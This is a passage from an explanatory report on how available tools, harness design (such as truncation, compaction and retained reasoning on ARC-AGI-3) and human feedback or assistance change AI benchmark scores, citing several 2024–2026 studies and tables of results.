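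The instruction is further evidence for the paper's explanation. It said that having a tool "does not limit your general knowledge" and that the models should answer directly when the tool didn't suit the question. (The paper calls it a one-sentence instruction, but the printed version has four.) With the instruction, the six models' average score rose to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. The models clearly had the knowledge, so the tool had lowered their performance without reducing their competence.

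The instruction made some models do worse on the questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS used the tool on 72.4% of them instead of 94.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6 points on these questions. But Llama improved from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the instruction didn't simply replace one kind of mistake with the other.

The researchers also asked the general questions after a conversation in which the model had already used the tool. Models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they got 232 other answers wrong that they had previously gotten right. The researchers ran each question only once in each condition, so chance may explain some of these changes.

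The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as three of the models it marked. This overlap is unlikely to have caused the main result, since the questions had short, simple answers and the judge marked those three models almost perfect without the tool. The choice of models is a greater limitation, because all six date from 2024 or 2025 and several are small or inexpensive versions. The test also offered only one narrow tool at a time, whereas many assistants now have a general set of tools, which gives them less reason to treat a question as off limits.

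Newer models seem less affected by irrelevant tools, at least in mathematics. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models competition-style problems along with small programs for the steps of the solution, then replaced those programs with irrelevant ones. GPT-5 fell from 99.2% to 99.0%, Claude 4.6 from 98.4% to 97.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 99.2% to 98.9%. The older GPT-4o-mini fell by about eight points. GPT-5 had used a tool on only 3.9% of the problems even when the right ones were available, so losing them could hardly lower its score. But these problems were easy for the newer models, and the test didn't include the kind of general questions that Flash-Lite declined to answer.

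### When a calculator lowers the score

A relevant tool can also do harm. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on five kinds of task. In one, the models answered questions about molecular properties, each of which a tool could calculate. They scored 46% to 57% by reasoning alone and 75% to 100% with the tools.

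For mathematics problems, the models had a calculator and an equation solver, which could carry out individual steps but not solve the whole problem. Four of the six models did worse with these tools than by reasoning alone, one did equally well and one gained a point. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56% to 30%.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the test with tools that always replied "no information". This works like a placebo in a drug trial. The model still has to read the tool descriptions, write its requests in the right format and stay within the limits on calls and text, but it learns nothing from the replies. Averaging the six mathematics scores gives 77% with reasoning alone, 65% with the empty tools and 68% with the working ones, so

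assistance gain = effect of the replies + effect of the procedure ≈ 3 − 12 = −9 points.

The division is only approximate, because empty replies can also change how often a model tries again. On questions about financial tables, four models sometimes kept calling the empty tools until they reached the call limit. Still, the division suggests that the calculator's answers helped these models a little, but that the act of using it hurt their performance more. A stronger model, or one with more practice in using tools, might lose much less.

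### Wording and the decision to call a tool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly wanted to know whether tools make comparisons between models more reliable. Tools seem likely to help, since a program gives the same result however someone words the question, but the wording can affect whether the model runs the program. When Qwen3-8B had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, it called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings. Under a fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself, reached its text limit and got the answer wrong.

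A model's accuracy under a given wording is

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀),

where c is the share of questions on which it calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. If a model gets 98% right when it calls and 50% when it doesn't, it will score about 93% under a wording that leads it to call nine times out of ten. Under a wording that leads it to call six times out of ten, it will score about 79%. Nothing about its knowledge of chemistry has changed.

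The researchers tested each pair of models under five wordings and measured how much the gap between their scores changed. For example, if model A leads model B by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, the gap has changed by 17 points. The median change on the molecule questions with tools was also 17 points. When the researchers put the tool's result directly into the question, so that no model had to call the tool, the median fell to 2 points.

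Across 15 pairs of models and four ways of writing each molecule, the gap between the two models was wider with tools than with reasoning alone in 37 of 60 comparisons, and narrower in 2. With tools, the leading model in 4 of the 15 pairs depended on how the molecules were written, and each model led by more than 5 points under at least one version. This happened in no pair when the models reasoned without tools. The practical loss was usually small, however. Choosing the best model under one version and using it with the others would lose an average of 3 points on the music questions and less than 1 point elsewhere.

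The cause differed between models. On some questions about networks, Llama 3.1 8B called its tools in almost every case under one wording and in fewer than a third of cases under another. Most of this difference came from a phrase asking for the answer alone, which the model apparently treated as a reason not to use a tool. Removing the phrase made its calls much more consistent, but helped Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 much less.

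Most of the tests required models to write their tool requests as ordinary text. When three of the models used their own built-in format for tool calls, they called a tool on every molecule question, and the researchers found no extra spread. On mathematics, the share of problems on which Qwen3-8B called a tool still ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the wording. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study how much wording affects tool use in the leading commercial models.

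### The same questions with tools on and off

In a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, and tested each version twice on the same 6,431 questions about charts, diagrams and mathematics. In one test, the model could make up to eight tool calls to enlarge parts of an image or run Python. In the other, it had neither tool. All other settings stayed the same.

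The versions differed in their training. Each first learned from worked examples with a certain number of tool calls, then from a reward for every correct answer. For the last version in the table, the researchers kept only the examples with the most reasoning before each call.

| Tool calls in the worked examples | Tools on | Tools off | Assistance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% | 67.7% | 0.0 points |
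| Two or three | 67.7% | 70.6% | −2.9 points |
| Four or more | 66.2% | 68.9% | −2.7 points |
| Four or more, with longer reasoning | 69.8% | 68.6% | +1.2 points |

The first two versions look equally good with tools, but the second is almost three points better without them, a difference that testing only with tools would have missed. The test has enough questions that gaps of nearly three points are unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be included. The 1.2-point gain is less certain, although there was a gain on all five sets of questions. Another training run might also give somewhat different results.

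Hu and colleagues compared scores over all the questions, including those where the model never used a tool. If they had counted only the questions where it chose to use one, they would have had the same problem Attali had with the GRE calculator. In Choi and colleagues' results, Claude 4.6 was right slightly less often when it used a suitable tool than when it didn't, perhaps because it used tools on harder problems.

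The third version in the table used a tool on only 5.4% of the questions, but having tools available lowered its overall score by 2.7 points. If all of the loss came from those questions, using a tool changed its answer from right to wrong on about half of them. Otherwise, offering the tools must also have changed its answers to some questions where it didn't use them, as happened with Flash-Lite. A third run with tools that return nothing, as in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, would help distinguish between these explanations.

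## How the software around a model changes its score

A harness can change a model's score even in a test that allows no tools. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so in a task that takes hundreds of calls, it can use only the earlier work that the harness sends back.

### Between one call and the next

Suppose a model is playing a computer game one move at a time. For each move, the harness and the model go through roughly these steps:

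1. The harness puts together a text with the standing instructions, its record of earlier moves and the current screen, and sends it to the model.
2. The model reasons privately, sometimes at great length, and then writes a short visible reply containing its move.
3. The harness finds the move in the reply and carries it out in the game.
4. The harness adds the reply and the new screen to its record.
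5. If the record no longer fits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at one time), the harness shortens it.

Harnesses differ most in how they keep and shorten the record. Some keep the model's private reasoning, while others keep only the visible reply. When space runs out, a harness may drop the oldest moves (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). It may also prompt the model to write notes to itself in its visible replies, so that the notes stay in the record.

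For example, a model may work out on its twelfth move that stepping on a blue square reverses the controls. If the harness keeps only its visible reply, "left", then before its thirteenth move the model has to work this out again from the record. Once the harness has cut the twelfth move from the record, the model can only find out by stepping on a blue square again.

### Games without instructions

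These choices have made an unusually large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize's harness accepts a model's moves either as action names in ordinary text or in a fixed data format.

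Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for official tests of commercial models, and 55 more for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each person played about nine games in a 90-minute session and earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game finished. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can finish all of them.

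The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Without the square it would get 10%. In an official run, the model wouldn't even get its 1%, because ARC Prize stops it after five times the human median, about 50 actions here, and an unfinished level scores zero.

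A model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 67%. The total score is the average of the game scores. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can do as much of both as its budget allows before each move.

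ARC Prize has described the human baseline in two ways. In the paper, it is the "upper median", which is the middle action count among people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. In its later account of its GPT-6 Astra results, ARC Prize calls it the median. Suppose four people finish a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 actions. The upper median is 14 and the ordinary median is 12, so a model that takes 14 actions scores 100% against the upper median and 73% against the ordinary one. With an odd number of finishers, the two medians are the same. ARC Prize may have changed the rule or only described it more loosely.

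### Why ARC Prize excluded special harnesses

When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. ARC Prize already knew that a model could do much better on some games with a special harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and tested those harnesses on all 25.

A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. On a variant of one game, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

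ARC Prize concluded that the model's failures were not caused by trouble reading the screens or sending valid moves, since it could evidently do both. It also concluded that a harness engineered for particular games was a poor way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Part of the score would reflect the intelligence of the people who built the harness, so ARC Prize excluded such harnesses from its official leaderboard and collected developers' own results with them on a separate one.

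The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't list TR87 or BP35 among the three games the researchers targeted, so the 97.1% on TR87 looks like a case where a harness carried over to a new game. BP35 shows that this doesn't always happen. The policy is still reasonable because developers could easily write hints about the public games into a harness. But two games are weak evidence about how far general improvements would carry over.

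ARC Prize said its official tests used no harness, although some software still had to pass the screens and moves back and forth. In this report's terms, the tests used a minimal harness, which included a message to the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

### OpenAI changes two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two causes in the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 screens. These covered fewer moves when a move set off an animation with several screens.

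OpenAI reran the public games with two features of its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to its models. One returned the model's private reasoning to it with each new request, and the other replaced truncation with compaction. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. With its earlier reasoning available, Sol no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning before each action, and OpenAI found that it learned better as a game went on. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two features.

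OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is this low partly because anyone slower than the baseline loses credit.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and ARC Prize says that scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress. ARC Prize's objection applies more to the 38.3% score than to the 25-point gain, because the same model played the same games in both conditions. The model received no advice about how to play in either condition.

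### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with both its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the context-management features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

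The table shows ARC Prize's results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
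| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the smallest difference between the harnesses is 35.9 points, which is 96% of the points Astra was missing in the Standard harness.

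The Adapter scored better and was also more efficient. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved in the public and semi-private games, it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

More reasoning usually helped a great deal in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Adapter. We would expect this if Astra has to work out the game again before each move in the Standard harness but can build on its earlier work in the Adapter.

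Contrary to the pattern, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With private reasoning turned off, the model may have reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Low effort could then have lowered the score by moving some useful reasoning out of the reply and into the private reasoning, which the harness discards.

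The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't fully explain the Adapter's effect. The Adapter raised Astra's score by 61.5 points at that setting. If Astra did no private reasoning there, it had none to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have produced the gain.

Astra's notes in the Standard harness were brief and precise. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. Notes like this leave out observations that seemed unimportant at the time. If one of those turns out to matter 50 moves later, the model can't go back and check it once truncation has removed the screen.

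### Which score is the right one?

ARC Prize thinks the Standard harness allows a fair comparison because every model gets the same interface. It also considers deciding what to remember part of the test. The harness provides all the information a player needs, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always depends on settings that readers rarely see, so it never measures the model alone. The company trains its models to reason with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A test that removes the earlier reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how the models will perform for users.

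The same interface is harder for some models than for others, because a model trained to rely on private reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than one trained to think in its visible replies. But each company's Adapter is different, so comparing two Adapter scores also partly compares how well the companies manage memory. That may be useful to a customer, but may not be what a researcher wants when studying what the models themselves can do.

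The Adapter also contains no strategies for the games. In Firestone's terms, it removes a limit on performance without supplying the answers, so the 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can learn these games. The 62.7% score measures how well it learns them with little more than its own notes and recent moves. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would probably play badly too, even if she could keep notes.

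According to the technology blog Noqta, Chollet similarly rules out harnesses made specially for the benchmark but accepts general API settings available to every customer, provided that the settings and cost are reported with the results. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. It has also said that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

After Astra's launch, many reports, including one from the technology news site TNW, compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW later corrected its comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

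The apparent improvement of 92.1 points combines a change of model with a change of harness:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2.

About 40% of the apparent improvement therefore came from changing the harness. The remaining 54.9 points are still a very large gain for a new model.

A comparison in the Adapter would need Sol's score on the semi-private games with the same settings. OpenAI's 38.3% isn't a substitute because it comes from the easier public games.

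TNW also reports that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result for the Adapter at maximum effort, and the published figure is close to ARC Prize's result for it at high effort. All six Adapter runs scored within about three points of one another, so picking the best one could make the model look only slightly better than it is.

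### Playing with a code sandbox

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which gave it a sandbox, a closed environment for running its own code. Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then wrote others for combat and for guards that moved. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

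Writing code helps a lot here because only moves in the real game count as actions in the scoring. Once a model has written an accurate simulation of a game, it can try thousands of sequences of moves in the simulation and play only the best one in the real game.

ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the PRO-LONG results measure what the model and its tools can do together. The same caution applies, to a lesser extent, to Astra's results without code, because Astra had a written record of the game while the people played from memory in a 90-minute session. In the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

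### Harnesses that change during the test

Some harnesses let a model rewrite parts of the harness itself. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the harness better in general or only on tasks it has already been used on.

The researchers began with Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. An AI system studied earlier attempts at 45 of the tasks and revised the harness, the software around the model. They used 10 more tasks to choose the best version and tested it on the other 34. Three models averaged 63.2% with both the original harness and the revised one.

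Wang and colleagues then tested the model on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, letting it revise the harness while playing each one. In the comparison condition, the model could also retry and learn from earlier attempts, but the harness stayed the same. Both conditions had a limit of 2,000 actions, and the researchers counted the best score reached.

| Model | Fixed harness | Model may revise its notes | Model may also revise its tools and other parts |
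|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1% | 25.9% | 38.2% |

Both models scored about 80% higher with the most freedom to revise the harness than with the fixed one. On TR87, one of the games in ARC Prize's example, Opus 4.8 went from 0.6% to 100%. On BP35, where the Duke harness had made no difference, Opus 4.8 never scored above 9%.

These gains came from fitting a harness to one game at a time, so they don't contradict ARC Prize's objection. Wang and colleagues think Terminal-Bench had less room for improvement because the models already did well on it, and because a command line and a simple prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. For someone who wants a harness for unfamiliar tasks, the result on the 34 held-out tasks is more informative than the 80% improvement.

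Average scores can also hide large differences between harnesses. Opus 4.8 averaged 44.3% in Claude Code and 43.3% in the fixed harness. But on one game it scored 10.5% in Claude Code and 100% in the fixed harness, and on another it scored 100% in Claude Code and 42.1% in the fixed harness. Chance may explain part of these differences. GPT-5.6 Terra's averages were themselves far apart, at 4.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 21.1% in the fixed harness.

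### What the model cannot look up again

Losing information matters most when the model can't recover it. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with short artificial tasks in which a model saw a fact early and needed it much later to choose one of ten options. One harness kept the whole history, while another dropped the oldest turns, including the fact. In some versions of the task, the model could look the fact up again.

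With the whole history, OpenAI's low-cost gpt-6-luna was right in all 200 episodes of each version. With the history truncated, it was still right in all 200 when it could look the fact up, because it did so. When it couldn't, it was right in only 15 of 200, close to what guessing would give. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was right in all 200 when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't. It scored lower than gpt-6-luna because it chose no option when the fact was missing, whereas gpt-6-luna usually guessed, and not because it had forgotten more.

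When gpt-6-luna couldn't look the fact up, inviting it to keep notes raised its score to only 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in only about a fifth of the episodes, though it used the fact correctly in all of those.

Truncation also cost about three to four times as much as keeping everything, even though it used 10% to 16% fewer tokens. Companies charge much less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and dropping the oldest turns changes the beginning. This may be part of why the Standard harness cost more than the Adapter in Astra's tests.

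Lencevicius then examined the differences between ARC Prize's two harnesses by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in the Standard harness, the Provider Adapter and two intermediate versions. Scores are percentages.

| How the harness handles the record | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, invites notes (Standard) | 18 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
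| Compaction, invites notes | 100 | 100 | 11 | 41 | 63 |
| Compaction, doesn't invite notes | 18 | 100 | 14 | 13 | 36 |
| Compaction, doesn't invite notes, retains reasoning (Adapter) | 100 | 100 | 14 | 73 | 72 |

Replacing truncation with compaction raised the average from 9% to 63% without returning any private reasoning to the model, closing 86% of the gap between the Standard harness and the Adapter. When the model was not invited to keep notes, the average fell to 36%, and retaining its reasoning then raised it to 72%. Notes and retained reasoning seem to help in partly the same way, so the gain measured for each depends on which is added first.

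The exact figures are shaky, as Lencevicius says. Each cell of the table counts only one run, and the games were among those with the largest known gap between the two harnesses. One result also replaced an earlier run after the limit on summary length changed. The model scored 71% on FT09 in the earlier run and 18% in the one that was counted. Counting the earlier run would raise the third average from 36% to 50%.

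The evidence that compaction helps is stronger. The Standard harness scored 58% on FT09 in one run and 18% in another, but its average would be only 19% even with the higher score. The result also fits Astra's large gain from the Adapter with no reasoning effort, although the two models come from different companies.

ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on this kind of memory because a model discovers the rules as it plays and later levels build on them. In the benchmark's published runs on the public games, Gemini 3.8 Flash cleared 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached with the Standard harness, and 47 of 50 with the Adapter. From the fourth level on, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the Adapter. The gap is wider in later levels, as we would expect if lost information matters more there. But a run ends at the first level the model can't clear, so these figures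 mostly show that the Adapter's runs got further.

### Engineering work in seven harnesses

Much professional work is different because the information stays in files that a model can open again. *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. In one task, the model must check a cost estimate against the drawings and write a memo with the corrected figures. The tasks come with an average of 61 files each, and the model can read documents, use spreadsheets and run code.

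The researchers tested most of their 14 models in seven publicly available harnesses, three times per task. The table shows the average scores of four models.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 50.6% | 43.2% | 34.9% | 22.3% |
| OpenHands | 49.9% | 31.1% | 33.4% | 22.9% |
| Codex | 49.3% | 40.3% | 34.7% | 25.3% |
| Hermes | 48.6% | 41.1% | 32.8% | 23.9% |
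| Antigravity | 48.4% | 41.7% | 33.8% | 23.0% |
| OpenCode | 47.4% | 38.4% | 34.5% | 24.4% |
| Pi | 47.3% | 40.2% | 33.0% | 23.8% |

Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6% depending on the harness, a range of 3.3 points. Some of that is probably chance, since its average in a given harness also varied a little between runs. For a typical model in the study, the best and worst harnesses were 3 points apart, while the best and worst models were about 50 points apart. So the very large harness effect in ARC-AGI-3 isn't general.

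The files may explain part of the contrast, because a model can reopen a drawing to find a cable length it has lost, much as gpt-6-luna could look up its missing fact. The choice of harnesses probably matters too, because developers built all seven for practical work. Models might have scored much lower on the same tasks with a harness that discarded their reasoning and oldest steps, but Han and colleagues didn't test one.

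The harness still affected some comparisons between models. Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Fable 5 by 8.3 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 2.3 points in OpenHands.

The software around a model could also affect the cost much more than the score. Opus 5.5 scored 47.4% in OpenCode at $12.53 per task and 49.3% in Codex at $35.15 per task.

### No single best harness

Different models can do best with different harnesses, so evaluators can't simply use one for all of them. In the engineering tests, Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 5.5 and the worst for GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The differences were larger in *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI development that gave models six long tasks, such as training a small language model from scratch or building software to run a large one. A model's index is the average, over the six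 tasks, of its result divided by that of a human-built system, so an index of 1 means that the model matched the human-built systems on average.

Four models with openly available parameters did the tasks in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Index in Claude Code | Index in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.656 | 0.373 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.607 | 0.223 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.599 | 0.624 |
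| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.487 | 0.697 |

DeepSeek ranked last of the four models in Claude Code but first in Codex, while GLM ranked first in Claude Code and third in Codex. None of the four models' developers made either harness, so evaluators can't resolve the disagreement between the rankings by testing each model in its own developer's product, as they could with Claude or GPT.

The index is sensitive to a few failures because a task without a valid result counts as zero. GLM failed two of the six tasks in Codex and none in Claude Code, and those two tasks account for about half of the difference between its scores. Zhou and colleagues used about 350 hours of computing on advanced chips for each pairing of model and harness, so measuring how often such failures recur would be expensive.

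## Help from other people, and people working with AI

Unlike a calculator, which gives the same answer to everyone who presses the same keys, a human helper can see where someone is stuck and decide how much to tell her. This is one reason examiners usually forbid help from colleagues. But an examiner who gives the help and keeps track of it can measure how much each person needs.

### Counting hints

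In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the example of two children who, working alone, could both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. With a little help from an adult, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other only those for nine-year-olds. He used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help. Psychologists later developed his idea into dynamic assessment, a family of methods in which help is part of the test.

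In a version that Ann Brown and Joseph Campione developed in the United States, the examiner prepares a fixed series of hints for each problem, from vague to specific. She gives the next hint only if the child is still stuck, and records how many the child needs. For example, the problem might be to find the next letter in the series A, C, F, J. The hints could be:

1. Look at how far it is from each letter to the next.
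2. It is two steps from A to C and three from C to F.
3. Each jump is one step longer than the one before.
4. Count five steps on from J.

Two children who both fail this problem alone would both score zero on an ordinary test. If one then finds the answer, O, after the first hint and the other needs all four, the first child was probably closer to solving it. The hints also show where each child was stuck. A child who needs only the first hint could find the rule once she knew where to look.

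The examiner can then give a related problem, such as Z, X, U, Q, in which the same rule runs backwards through the alphabet. A child who needed four hints the first time and none the second has learned something she can use without help, which Salomon and colleagues would call an effect *of* the help. If she needs four hints again, she may only have been following instructions.

The number of hints a child needs depends on how the examiner wrote them, and a fixed series may miss a particular child's difficulty. The Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein let examiners respond more freely. That can reveal more of what a child can learn, but it makes different examiners' results harder to compare.

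Evaluators can use the same procedure with a language model. When Claude Opus 4.5 stalled on Anthropic's hiring test, Hume gave it a very vague hint. The hint was enough, so the model must already have known the technique.

Another variation leaves out a fact and supplies it only if the model asks. Suppose a client wants a leaflet translated into Portuguese but doesn't say whether it is for readers in Brazil or Portugal. A model that guesses will sometimes pick the wrong one, a mistake it could avoid by asking. An ordinary benchmark with complete instructions can't distinguish models that ask from models that guess. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definite answers, although a good partner has to notice what it doesn't know.

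### Freelance jobs before and after feedback

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, has tested how much models gain from an expert's comments. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 322 simple, well-defined, fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for, including translation, financial planning and engineering. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 criteria and labelled them by importance. A model completed a job only if it met every criterion labelled critical or important.

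All three models used the same simple harness, which let them read text attachments and save files but not search the web. After the first attempt, a freelancer marked each criterion as passed or failed and explained why. The model then got another try at most of the jobs it had failed.

| Model | Completed on the first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
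| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The gains of 11 to 14 points combine the effects of feedback and a second try. If every job were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Gemini would pass 19.9% of its failed jobs on a second try without feedback, slightly more than the 18.0% it passed with feedback. The jobs it failed were probably harder than average, so it would have passed fewer than 19.9% on a retry without feedback, but finding the actual rate would require testing this.

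The feedback was also very specific, much like the last hints in the letter problem, because it told the model which criteria it had missed. A real client might give vaguer comments, or care about something that isn't in the criteria. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria favour things that are quick to check, and that the criteria don't fully capture taste or polish.

Feedback nearly removed Claude's lead over Gemini in engineering and architecture, the largest category with 91 jobs. Claude completed 56% of these jobs on the first attempt and Gemini 33%. After feedback, the figures were 60% and 56%. A company that plans to have an engineer check the work might therefore choose a different model from one that plans to use the first draft.

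Whether an expert's time is worth paying for depends on the value of the job. Yi and colleagues calculate the expected net value of a way of working as

net value = sV − c,

where s is the chance of success, V is the value of the finished job and c is the cost. Feedback pays off when V is greater than its extra cost divided by the increase in s. If feedback added an average of $10 to the cost of each GPT-5 job, it would pay off for jobs worth more than about $72, or 10 / (0.335 − 0.196).

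### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

More often, a person does the work and the model helps. Developers usually report how well a model does by itself, but an early trial with physicians gave readers a reason to doubt that a person using the model will do at least as well.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the physicians could use their normal references, such as UpToDate and Google, and a random half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been public, so the model can't have trained on them. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians marked the answers without knowing which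 group they came from.

The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each, using a prompt they had refined in advance.

| Condition | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual references | 74% |
| Physicians with their usual references and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After allowing for differences between physicians and cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored an estimated 2 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial makes a large gain unlikely but is compatible with a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it, but this estimate is less precise (interval 2 to 30) because the model gave only 18 answers.

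Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians' prompts were worse than the researchers' prompt. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used such a chatbot at most once before. Those who used chatbots more than once a month seemed to gain more, about 5 points, but the interval for this group runs from −7 to 16. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

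GPT-4's 92% also doesn't show that it would have done better than the physicians on a ward, because clinicians had already done a large part of the diagnosis by examining the patients, choosing the relevant findings and writing them up.

Bean and colleagues found a similar gap with members of the public, who read a description of someone's symptoms and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Chatbots working alone identified relevant conditions much more often than people who used the same chatbots. Those people did no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would at home.

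### When a pair beats its better half

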